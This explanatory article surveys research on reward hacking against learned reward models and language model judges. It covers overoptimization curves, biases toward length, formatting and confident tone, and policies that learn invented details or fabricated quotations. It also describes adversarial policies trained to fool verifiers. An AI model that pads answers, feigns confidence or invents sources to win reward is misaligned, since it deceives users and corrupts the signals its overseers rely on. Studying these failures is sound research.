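# How learned reward models and language model judges are fooled, and whether the exploits form a closed list

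## What is a learned verifier, and what counts as exploiting one?

A learned verifier is a trained model that scores or accepts another model's output. Developers of language models use learned verifiers where no simple program can check the work. A few lines of code can check the answer to an arithmetic problem, but not whether an essay is good or medical advice is sound, and people are too slow and expensive to read every draft a model produces in training. So the verifier grades the drafts, and training pushes the model that wrote them, called the policy, toward whatever the verifier scores highly.

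The verifier's score, called the proxy reward, stands in for quality and is sometimes wrong. A policy can therefore raise its score by giving better answers or by giving the kind of answer that the verifier overrates. Researchers tell these apart with a more trusted measurement, the reference reward, such as an exact answer checker or a panel of stronger judges. When the proxy reward rises while the reference reward stalls or falls, they call this overoptimization or reward hacking. They often cite Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

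### Reward models and judges

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Its training data are comparisons: an annotator saw two responses to the same prompt and picked one. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, set it out in its standard form:

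P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average, over all comparisons, of

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

which shrinks as the chosen response pulls ahead of the rejected one. Only differences enter the formula, so a single score means nothing in isolation. And anything that helps predict the annotators' choices lowers the loss, whether or not it makes a response better.

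A language model judge is a general or fine-tuned language model with a grading prompt. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three arrangements. In single-answer grading the judge gives one response a score, in pairwise comparison it picks the better of two or declares a tie, and in reference-guided grading the prompt also includes a reference solution. On ten maths questions, each graded twice with the answers in swapped order, GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct in 14 of 20 gradings with the default prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference solution. A verifier's false-positive rate for a given bad response is how often it accepts that response as correct.

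The newest common arrangement is the rubric, a list of weighted criteria that the judge checks one by one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt and computed

r = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

where cⱼ is 1 if the judge decides that criterion j holds and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is its weight. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a version with negative criteria, in which a response earns credit for each listed fault that the judge does not find. The arrangements also combine: *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) treats references and rubrics as additions to a pairwise prompt. Nor are they only evaluation tools. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on single ratings, on reference-guided ratings and on rubric scores. Their best rubric variant, where the judge read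 the whole rubric and gave one overall rating, beat plain single ratings by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations.

### How a score steers a policy

The simplest use of a score is best-of-n selection: sample n responses and keep the one with the highest proxy reward.

y = the yᵢ with the largest r(yᵢ), for i = 1 … n

Best-of-n sampling shifts the distribution of outputs without changing any weights. Researchers measure this shift by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(new probability / starting probability) over the new policy's responses, in units called nats. The usual formula for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 0.64 nats at n = 4 and 5.9 at n = 1,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this formula is an upper bound and not always the exact value.

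Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. With a KL penalty, training maximizes

average of r(y) − β · KL(P ‖ P₀)

where P₀ is the starting policy, P the trained one, and β the price of moving away. The exact optimum has a closed form:

P(y) = P₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

with Z a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads this as a belief update, with the starting policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. A response that the starting policy would never produce stays at probability zero, however high its score. The size of the scores matters too, since doubling them all is the same as halving β. As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out, two reward models that rank every pair of responses identically can therefore train different policies.

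Much current training uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the policy samples a group of responses, 64 in that work, and the verifier scores them all. Each response then gets an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training raises the probability of the tokens in responses with positive advantage and lowers it for the rest, with a cap on how far any single update can go. The original method adds a KL term to the loss to penalize drift from a reference policy, though some later work, such as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), omits it. GRPO rewards a response for scoring higher than the other responses in its group, and dividing by the standard deviation can turn a tiny difference in score into a full-sized update.

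### A worked example

Suppose a verifier's score equals true quality plus 0.003 for every word. A correct 80-word answer of quality 1.0 scores 1.0 + 0.24 = 1.24. A wrong 400-word answer of quality 0.2 scores 0.2 + 1.2 = 1.40. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that 0.16 gap gives the wrong answer a 54% chance of winning a comparison, so the verifier appears to barely separate the two.

If we optimize a policy against this proxy reward with β = 0.1, starting from a policy that gives each answer half the time, the weights exp(r/β) differ by a factor of exp(1.6), or about 4.95. The optimal policy therefore gives the wrong answer 83% of the time. Average proxy reward rises from 1.32 to 1.37, while average quality drops from 0.60 to 0.33. The optimal policy's KL divergence from the starting policy is only 0.24 nats. With β = 1, the optimal policy would give the wrong answer 54% of the time.

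Best-of-4 does even worse, returning the wrong answer 94% of the time, because it is right only when all four samples are correct. The true divergence here is 0.46 nats, below the formula's 0.64, because the samples repeat the same two answers and choosing between identical answers changes nothing. A GRPO group with two copies of each answer gives the wrong ones an advantage of +1 and the right ones −1, the same as if the scores differed by 16 instead of 0.16.

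For the length bonus to make up a quality deficit of 0.8, the wrong answer needs at least 267 more words than the right one. A test set whose answers never differ that much in length would contain no such reversal, and the verifier would pass.

### Bias, exploit and attack

Because of that threshold, three kinds of evidence need separate names. A bias is a verifier's consistent preference for a feature that does not make a response better, and researchers usually measure it on a fixed set of responses. An exploit is a kind of response that gains proxy reward through the verifier's error rather than through quality. Exploits that work through the same error form an exploit family. An attack is a deliberate search for an exploit, though ordinary training may also produce exploits that nobody sought.

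Lamparth and colleagues describe a gap between the fixed data on which developers audit a reward model and the responses that an optimized policy produces. They prove that no score computed on the audit data alone can certify that a repair worked. A measured bias may never become an exploit if the policy seldom produces the pattern that triggers it. The relevant quantity at the start of training is exposure, which is the pattern's propensity (how often the policy produces it) multiplied by the verifier's false-positive rate for it.

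*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an exploit that appeared during ordinary GRPO training on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 0.50 to 0.33. The logged KL divergence was still below 0.01. This value is probably not comparable to those for best-of-n, which run to whole nats, because GRPO's loss averages the divergence over tokens.

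A deliberate attack can fool a reward model far more often than ordinary training does. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compared a policy trained purely to fool a reward model with one trained for too long, at three times the best number of steps. An attempt succeeded if the target model scored a response above an alternative that a stronger reference model rated higher. On test prompts, the over-trained policy succeeded 7.6% of the time and the adversarial one 100%. Under a stricter criterion, which required the reference score to be very low, the figures were 1.3% and 100%. The setting was synthetic and the adversarial policy had four tries per prompt, but that can't explain such a wide gap. A successful attack therefore proves that fooling responses exist, but it is little evidence of whether normal training would find them.

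These methods form a scale of increasing optimization strength:

1. Hand-made edits. A researcher changes a response in a way that should not help and checks whether the score rises. Zheng and colleagues put a reworded copy of a list in front of the original list, which added length and no information.
2. Best-of-n selection, which can only pick among responses that the starting policy already produces.
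3. Policy training, which moves the policy step by step and can make a rare response common.
4. A policy trained only to fool the verifier, with no pull toward quality at all.

When a policy's outputs change during training, the change does not by itself identify the cause. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) make this point about proxy failures in general in *EvalSafetyGap*. For example, a policy whose responses grow longer may be exploiting its verifier, or it may be responding to a quirk of the optimizer that would appear even with a perfect verifier. *OR Else* (2026) notes earlier work that traced some growth in response length to GRPO's own objective.

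### The overoptimization curves

The standard picture of what happens as optimization gets stronger comes from an OpenAI paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements required, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which the researchers used to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked how the gold model scored them.

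It rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two curves fitted the data:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β·log d)

Here α sets the initial gain and β the rate at which overoptimization reduces it (this β is not the penalty weight above). Setting the slope to zero gives a best-of-n peak at d = α/(2β), with a gold score of α²/(4β). Gao and colleagues fixed the form of the best-of-n curve on data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models had smaller β, and so higher peaks, for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Larger policies gained less from optimization but overoptimized by about the same amount. The KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score available at a given distance.

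Gao and colleagues attributed the fall in the score mostly to responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where features that used to go with quality no longer do. Well-behaved random noise in the proxy would not explain the fall, because selecting on quality plus such noise would still raise quality, only less efficiently. Gao and colleagues also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that could.

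Rafailov and colleagues later found the same pattern in policies trained directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. They used three methods, of which direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best known. Win rates as judged by GPT-4 rose and then fell as the KL budget grew, and Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted them well. With loose budgets, the best results often came after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

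Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer an explanation for the rising part. Their model treats optimization as using noisy comparisons to pick the best of a series of random draws. The best of N normal draws lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean, and picking it produces a KL divergence of roughly log N nats, so the gain grows with the square root of KL. But M comparisons can inform a choice among at most 2M responses, which caps the gain at a level proportional to √(log M). In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold score followed that form closely (R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy, though plain log M reached 0.990). More preference data therefore pushes the peak back only slowly. If the ceiling were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600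 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

Retraining the verifier on fresh feedback during the run seems to follow a similar pattern. Gao and colleagues calculated that k rounds should add an amount proportional to log k. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes retraining as slowing overoptimization, with smaller gains each round.

Results for language model judges are less regular. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used judges of various sizes to train story-writing policies by DPO on fresh pairs of responses, and rated the results with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. Judges that reasoned before their verdict were more accurate on fixed data than judges that answered at once, but in seven of eight matched settings the reasoning judges produced policies with lower peak ratings. One judge checkpoint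 with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later checkpoint with 82.3%. Policy size mattered more than Gao and colleagues had found. Under a reasoning judge, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and a 4-billion one around step 320, though Gao and colleagues located their peaks by KL rather than by step, so the two findings do not clearly conflict. The weakest KL regularization tested gave the highest gold ratings, which suggests that those runs had not yet reached the point where stronger regularization would help.

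Raychev and colleagues' gold judge was a learned verifier from the same model family as the judges it was checking. When they had a different, larger judge compare the policies on 80 outputs, it favoured the answer-at-once side 42 times, which is close to chance. In one setting, when the policy's gold rating peaked, 94% of its stories began with the same line.

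## Why do long and formatted answers score well?

In most preference data, the chosen answers are slightly longer than the rejected ones. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT (long answers to open questions, compared by people), 59.6% of pairs of Stack Exchange answers ranked by upvotes, and 63.1% of pairs in RLCD (synthetic conversations). *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives 58% for test pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data.

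A lean of 58 to 42 sounds harmless, but optimization can turn it into something much larger. Take a reward model that has learned nothing except which of two answers is longer. Its loss is lowest when its predictions match the data, so it gives the longer answer a lead of

log(0.58 / 0.42) ≈ 0.32

Suppose a policy chooses between a short and a long version of every answer, equal in quality, and initially picks each half the time. With a reward gap of 0.32 in favor of the long version, the closed-form optimum for KL-penalized training multiplies the odds of the long version by exp(0.32/β). At β = 0.1 that factor is about 25, so the trained policy writes the long version 96% of the time.

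A real reward model can use more than length to score answers, but length is much easier to learn than quality. Singhal and colleagues tracked a reward model's confidence on each training pair over several passes through the data. Its confidence stayed close to zero on most pairs. Where it was high, the model usually gave the longer answer the higher score, and most of its confident mistakes also favored the longer answer. On WebGPT, the model agreed with annotators only 61.5% of the time, yet among eight answers to the same question, its scores correlated with length at 0.72.

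Uneven data can't be the whole cause. When Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until the preferred and rejected answers had the same average length, the correlation between length and reward vanished on WebGPT, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD the correlation stayed almost as high after balancing, at 0.62. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) treats length as a confounder, meaning that it is associated with quality in the data but is not itself quality.

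### What training did with the preference

Early experiments found the amplification that the arithmetic predicts. Singhal and colleagues trained policies with PPO (proximal policy optimization, then the standard reinforcement learning method), and average output length grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To see how much of the gain in reward came from length alone, they sorted outputs by length into 20-token bins and compared rewards within each bin before and after training. Only 2% of the gain remained on WebGPT and 27% on RLCD. On Stack Exchange, where answers were already close to the length limit, 53% remained.

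They then dropped the reward model and trained on a formula that looked only at length:

r = 1 − | length / L − 1 |

with L a target length. The resulting policies beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained with the learned reward models managed 58% and 63%. The annotators here were simulated by language models and may have favoured length themselves, but that doesn't fully explain the result. Picking the longest of eight samples gave even longer answers on WebGPT (141 tokens against 118) and won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding, so that the policy had to become more descriptive in order to become longer.

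Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same problem. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a model with DPO on Anthropic dialogue data in which preferred answers were on average only 5% longer than rejected ones. The model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data, and weaker KL regularization made them even longer.

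Padding helps less as answers get longer, though. When Zhao and colleagues fitted a curve to reward against length, it rose steeply for short answers and flattened for long ones, in some cases dipping slightly for the longest. A fixed bonus per word is therefore only a rough model of the bias.

### Bold text, lists and emojis

Length is the best-studied surface feature, but Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) showed in *From Lists to Emojis* that layout has a similar effect. For each of six patterns, such as bold text, they made 200 pairs by taking responses that contained the pattern and removing it without changing anything else. A verifier unaffected by the pattern would choose the formatted version about half the time. For six of their seven verifiers, the table gives the percentage of pairs in which each chose the formatted version, with a tie counting as half.

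| Verifier | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | "Sure" opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (judge) | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| Skywork-Critic (judge) | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 77.8 | 75.0 | 85.0 |
| Pairwise model, Llama 3 | 97.0 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.3 | 84.8 | 47.8 |
| FsfairX (reward model) | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| ArmoRM (reward model) | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
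| OffsetBias (reward model) | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 62.0 | 30.5 |

Six of the seven verifiers favoured bold text, while Zephyr, a DPO-trained model, chose it in only 37.5% of pairs. There is little agreement on other formatting. For example, adding an emoji helps an answer with GPT-4 Turbo but hurts it with FsfairX. A policy that has learned to format its answers for one verifier may therefore score lower with another.

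These percentages measure how consistent a preference is, not how strong. A reward model almost never gives two responses the same score, so if it always added a tiny bonus for bold text, the bold version would have a win rate near 100%. A judge can declare a tie, and GPT-4 Turbo did so in 53% of the list pairs. It chose the list in 44.5% and the plain version in 2.5%.

How exploitable formatting is depends on how much quality it can outweigh, and the evidence on that is mostly anecdotal. Zhang and colleagues give two examples in which GPT-4 ranked answer B above answer A until they added formatting to A. In one, both answers were correct and B was slightly more rigorous. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) includes a case in which the formatted answer was false. The question was why leaves change colour. One response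 invented an "autumn hormone" and set it out in bold text over several paragraphs, while the other gave the correct explanation in two plain sentences. FsfairX scored the false one −3.0312 and the true one −3.0468. Under the Bradley–Terry formula that is only a 50.4% preference for the false answer, but best-of-n selection between the two would return it every time.

Human annotators share some of these tastes. In existing preference datasets, Zhang and colleagues found that both people and GPT-4 preferred longer answers, bold text, lists, exclamation marks and affirmative openings, and that GPT-4's preference was usually stronger. Only GPT-4 showed a preference for emojis and links. These counts don't control for content, so some of the preference may arise because better models also format their answers more.

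A reward model can learn to prefer lists or bold text from very little data. Zhang and colleagues removed every example with either format from a preference dataset, then added back a small number of pairs in which only the preferred response had the format. When list pairs made up 0.14% of the data, the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 71.5%, and at 0.7% it reached 77.5%. With bold pairs at 0.7%, its preference for bold text rose from 57.5% to 88%. This is probably because the two responses in an added pair differ only in the format, so training can lower the loss on that pair only by rewarding the format, and the cleaned dataset has no examples that penalize it.

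The researchers then optimized policies against a reward model that they had biased toward both patterns. Best-of-n selection had a modest effect. As n grew, the share of answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. Training moved a different policy, one that almost never used bold text, much further:

| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
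|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| DPO, three rounds with fresh samples | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |

Both DPO runs used the same number of reward model queries, so the extra bias came from resampling. In each round, the reward model ranks the policy's newly formatted answers, so a pattern that was almost absent at the start can be common by the third round.

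This did not clearly make the policies worse at anything. Accuracy on grade-school maths rose from 76.9% to 80.5% under three-round DPO but fell to 73.6% under PPO. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions judged by GPT-4, the three-round policy's length-corrected win rate rose from 10.2% to 33.1%. Some of that gain may be real improvement, and some may come from GPT-4 rewarding the bold text.

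### Newer reward models can overcorrect

Developers have since curated their training data against length bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models to see how well this worked. Three are Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which share a training recipe but are built on different language models (Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 with 8 billion and Qwen3 with 0.6 billion). The fourth is an 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and the fifth is an older DeBERTa model that OpenAssistant released in 2023. At the time of the study, the Llama-based Skywork model led RewardBench 2, a standard test of how well reward models rank responses, and the other three newer models were not far behind.

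The length experiment used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. A small language model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers took one correct and one incorrect solution. The same model then wrote a longer version of the correct solution. The original correct solutions averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the longer correct ones 477. A reward model unaffected by length would score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often whether it was given the original or the longer version.

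| Reward model | Prefers concise correct answer to incorrect | Prefers verbose correct answer to incorrect | Score–length correlation, open-ended prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +0.17 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | +0.09 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | +0.07 |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −0.06 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | +0.13 |

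DeBERTa scored 83.7% by favouring the long answer, which in this design was always correct. When the answers were similar in length, its accuracy was at chance.

The four newer models make the opposite error and penalize length. Padding the correct solution raised the AllenAI model's preference for the short wrong answer from 19% to 44%. All four models still chose the correct answer more often than not.

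The lower scores are unlikely to be mainly a deserved penalty for mistakes the small model introduced while padding. In a further test, Fein and colleagues found the direction in each reward model's internal activations that separates verbose from concise correct answers, and removed it. Accuracy on verbose answers rose from 56.2% to 75.5% for the AllenAI model and from 71.0% to 81.4% for the larger Qwen-based one, and accuracy on concise answers hardly changed. For the Llama-based Skywork model, accuracy on verbose answers rose only from 67.7% to 69.8%.

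The penalty does not apply to every kind of prompt. On AlpacaEval prompts with 64 candidate answers each (the table's last column), four of the five models mildly favoured longer answers. Selecting the highest-scoring answer magnifies even a weak correlation between score and length. If both were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.13 would make the best of 64 answers about 0.3 standard deviations longer than average. So the Llama-based Skywork model gives lower scores to padded arithmetic but slightly favours longer answers to open questions, a difference that a single figure for "length bias" would hide.

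Language model judges are just as divided over length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested judges released in 2024 and 2025 by adding filler to answers and measuring which version each judge preferred. A positive score means the judge preferred the longer version. The scores were +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4.

### Preferences for a particular model's style

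Fein and colleagues also looked for a subtler surface feature: whether a response reads like the work of a particular language model. They took 4,800 responses by 24 models and computed how probable each response was under each of ten language models. For a response y to a prompt x, the score for model m is

s(m) = log P(y given x, under m) / (length of y in bytes)

Every model gives easy, predictable text a high score, so they subtracted the median score of the other nine models from m's score. The difference is positive when a response is more typical of m than of the other nine. They then correlated the difference with the reward.

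The correlations were weak on average (0.08 to 0.12 in absolute value), but some were much larger. Text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tended to score higher with all five reward models, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The largest corresponds to about 14% of the variance in reward ranks. For other styles, the direction of the correlation depended on the reward model. Text typical of Llama 2 7B tended to score higher with DeBERTa (+0.16) but lower with the Llama-based Skywork model (−0.21).

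Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models may pick up the styles of the models whose outputs fill their training data. That can't explain everything, because the DeBERTa model favours the style of Qwen2.5 despite being older. The analysis also doesn't hold quality fixed, as the maths experiment does, so text in that style may score well because it is better on average. The finding is a reason to be careful about pairing a policy with a reward model that favours the policy's style, but it is weaker evidence of a bias than the length result.

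### When is length a sign of quality?

The same doubt applies to length. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-4 tended to choose the longer of two pieces of creative writing, but noted that this doesn't prove a bias, since the longer piece may have been better. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) separated an answer's desirability (qualities such as relevance and logic) from its "information mass", or how much it tells the reader. Prompts for detailed answers produced more information and higher win rates than prompts for concise ones. However, a language model picked the winners, so the experiment helps explain what such judges reward but doesn't show whether readers benefit.

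A fairer test checks whether a verifier can tell filler from substance. *Judging the Judges* did this by padding some answers with filler and cutting material out of complete ones. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the complete answers to the cut ones but did not reward filler, so by this standard their preference for the longer answer is not a bias. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did show a bias, because they favoured the padded versions.

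Correcting for length can make a reward model undervalue elaborate answers that are better. Shinoda and colleagues estimated how much of a score length predicts and subtracted it. They tested this correction on RM-Bench, which includes pairs in which the better response is the plainer one and pairs in which it is the more elaborate one. For FsfairX, accuracy rose from 49.8% to 80.1% on the first kind and fell from 88.4% to 59.6% on the second. Overall accuracy was 71.3% both before and after. Lamparth and colleagues cite similar results for two methods applied in training, which more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted the longer answer.

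*BiasReducer* (2026) uses a test set of pairs in which one response is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and has at least as much formatting, but people preferred the shorter one. Such pairs expose a verifier that favors longer responses. But a verifier that always chose the shorter response would get every pair right, so a good score means little without a matching set in which the longer response is better.

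A preference for longer answers can become exploitable even if it is justified on existing data, because a policy under optimization can add words without adding content.

Sometimes the bias toward length is already in the annotations. In comparisons of answers to clinical cases, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the winning responses were systematically longer but tended to do worse on the criteria most important for safety. Even a reward model that reproduced those preferences perfectly could steer a policy toward long, less safe advice.

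## Why can a confident wrong answer beat a hesitant right one?

A verifier can easily measure an answer's length, but it often can't check whether the answer is true. A reward model doesn't look up court cases or search newspaper archives, so it has to judge claims it can't check by how they are presented. People who know an answer tend to give it directly, with specific details, sources and the right technical terms. In ordinary writing these signs therefore correlate with truth, but a policy can produce all of them whether or not its answer is correct.

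Suppose direct answers in the preference data are correct 70% of the time and hedged answers 50%. Annotators pick the correct answer, and toss a coin if both are right or both are wrong. The direct answer then wins 60% of comparisons. A reward model that can't check the answers minimizes its loss by giving directness a bonus of log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405, and a direct answer gets that bonus even when it is wrong.

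Suppose a policy hedges on nine in ten of the questions it is unsure about. KL-penalized training with β = 0.1 multiplies its odds of answering directly by exp(0.405/0.1), or about 58, so it then hedges on only one in seven. The training adds no knowledge, and the policy's direct answers now include most of its guesses. Directness is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is correct, but the reward model still gives directness the same bonus.

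### What a hedge costs

Fein and colleagues, whose length experiment used five reward models, tested the same five for this bias. They first set out how an unbiased reward model that is competent at a task should rank four versions of an answer:

r(correct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong)

A hedge should slightly lower the score of a right answer and raise the score of a wrong one. The direct versions read "The answer is X", and the hedged ones began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The questions came from GSM8K in multiple-choice form, MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), PlausibleQA (factual questions with believable wrong options) and BigBench (a mixture of reasoning tasks). The middle columns below give the percentage of cases in which each model scored the hedged wrong answer above the direct wrong one. The last column gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage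 points, when only the correct answer was hedged.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench | Accuracy lost to a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 26.7 | 37.6 | 31.2 | 38.9 | 9.4 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 1.8 | 2.9 | 6.0 | 10.3 | 30.6 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 3.3 | 6.1 | 23.9 | 16.8 | 23.1 |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 5.6 | 28.3 | 62.6 | 8.5 | 22.6 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 | 2.4 | 8.3 | 10.0 | 27.1 |

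Overall, every model preferred the direct wrong answer, and the only exception among the 20 combinations of model and dataset was the AllenAI model on PlausibleQA. The average loss of accuracy was 22.6 points, which is more worrying because it means the hedge often outweighed being right. In 15 of the 20 combinations, the direct wrong answer beat the hedged right one more than half the time. DeBERTa's small loss doesn't show that it resists this effect, since a model that often ranks answers near chance has little accuracy to lose.

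The preference for directness also depended little on whether the reward model could identify the right answer. On MMLU questions where the Llama-based Skywork model ranked the plain answers correctly, it preferred the direct version of the correct answer 99.7% of the time. Where it ranked them wrongly, it did so 98.6% of the time. Fein and colleagues then adapted their length correction to hedging by removing the hedging direction from the model's activations, and the rates fell to 65.4% and 33.7%. So the model did contain some information about its own reliability, which its nearly uniform preference for directness had hidden.

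A standard benchmark would not have exposed any of this. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% both before and after the removal.

### Confidence as a number

Some prompts require a model to state its confidence, and reward models give higher rewards to responses with high confidence scores. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) appended a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), to each response in pairs from the original RewardBench. When the two responses were otherwise identical, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the one with the high score, whether the response was good or bad. When the bad response had the high score and the good response had the low one, the models gave the bad response a higher reward much more often than they had without scores.

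Preference datasets contain few responses with explicit confidence scores, so the models more likely learned this preference from a general association between sounding sure and winning comparisons than from the scores themselves.

The trained policies showed a matching change. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, models stated a fairly wide range of confidence levels before preference training, but mostly levels near the top of the scale after training with PPO or DPO. In Leng and colleagues' own runs, ordinary PPO generally improved accuracy but worsened calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so a policy can become more overconfident even as it gets more answers right.

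Leng and colleagues tried two repairs. The first fine-tunes the reward model on copies of each response with high and low scores attached, using the loss

−log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

so that confidence raises the reward of a preferred response and lowers that of a rejected one. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy on GSM8K, this cut calibration error by 6.44 points relative to ordinary PPO, and accuracy rose by 2.73 points.

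The second repair leaves the reward model alone. It strips the confidence statement from the response, scores what is left as q, and computes

r = q + 2 · (q − m) · (s − 0.5)

where m is a running average of recent scores and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer that scores one point above average gains a full point at maximum confidence, and one that scores a point below average loses a point. This also reduced overconfidence, but the formula is linear in s. A policy that expects to score even slightly above average does best by claiming total certainty, and one that expects to score slightly below does best by claiming none. It never pays to report 60%. Nor does either repair use the true answers. They tie confidence to what annotators preferred or what the reward model scores highly, so a convincing falsehood can still earn its confidence bonus.

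Fein and colleagues repeated the test on their newer models with the words "low", "medium" and "high". For each correct answer, they recorded which word the reward model scored highest and correlated that with whether the model had ranked the correct answer first. The correlation was highest for the Llama-based Skywork model, at 0.35, and zero for DeBERTa. Fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in the larger Qwen-based model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in the Llama-based Skywork model. In the Skywork model, the preference for confident statements seems to have partly reflected knowledge, which the correction removed along with the bias.

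### Invented details

Specific detail has the same effect as a confident tone. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used a language model to propose features that a reward model might overrate. Other language models then rewrote responses to add each feature while changing as little else as possible. A feature counted as a candidate bias if it raised the reward but a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, didn't prefer the rewritten responses. They tested Skywork-V2-8B, which is from the same series as three of Fein's models.

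One set of prompts asked about plausible-sounding events that never happened. A good answer would be that the event can't be confirmed. Adding invented details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, which corresponds to a 93% preference for the invented version under the Bradley–Terry formula. The judge preferred that version in only 15.6% of comparisons.

The rewriting instructions required each response to keep refusing or complying as before, and to keep roughly the same length and tone, so the reward model's scores probably don't just reflect a preference for answers over refusals. Language models did the rewriting and may have introduced other differences, though Wang and colleagues used three different rewriters to limit this.

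The search also found unsourced quotations from named officials. In one case, the original response said it could not provide information about a newspaper's corrections. The rewrite said the same, then quoted the paper's editor-in-chief, supposedly called Jane Doe, as saying "That's false." Other candidates were using technical terms from cognitive psychology and pretending to have just run a search.

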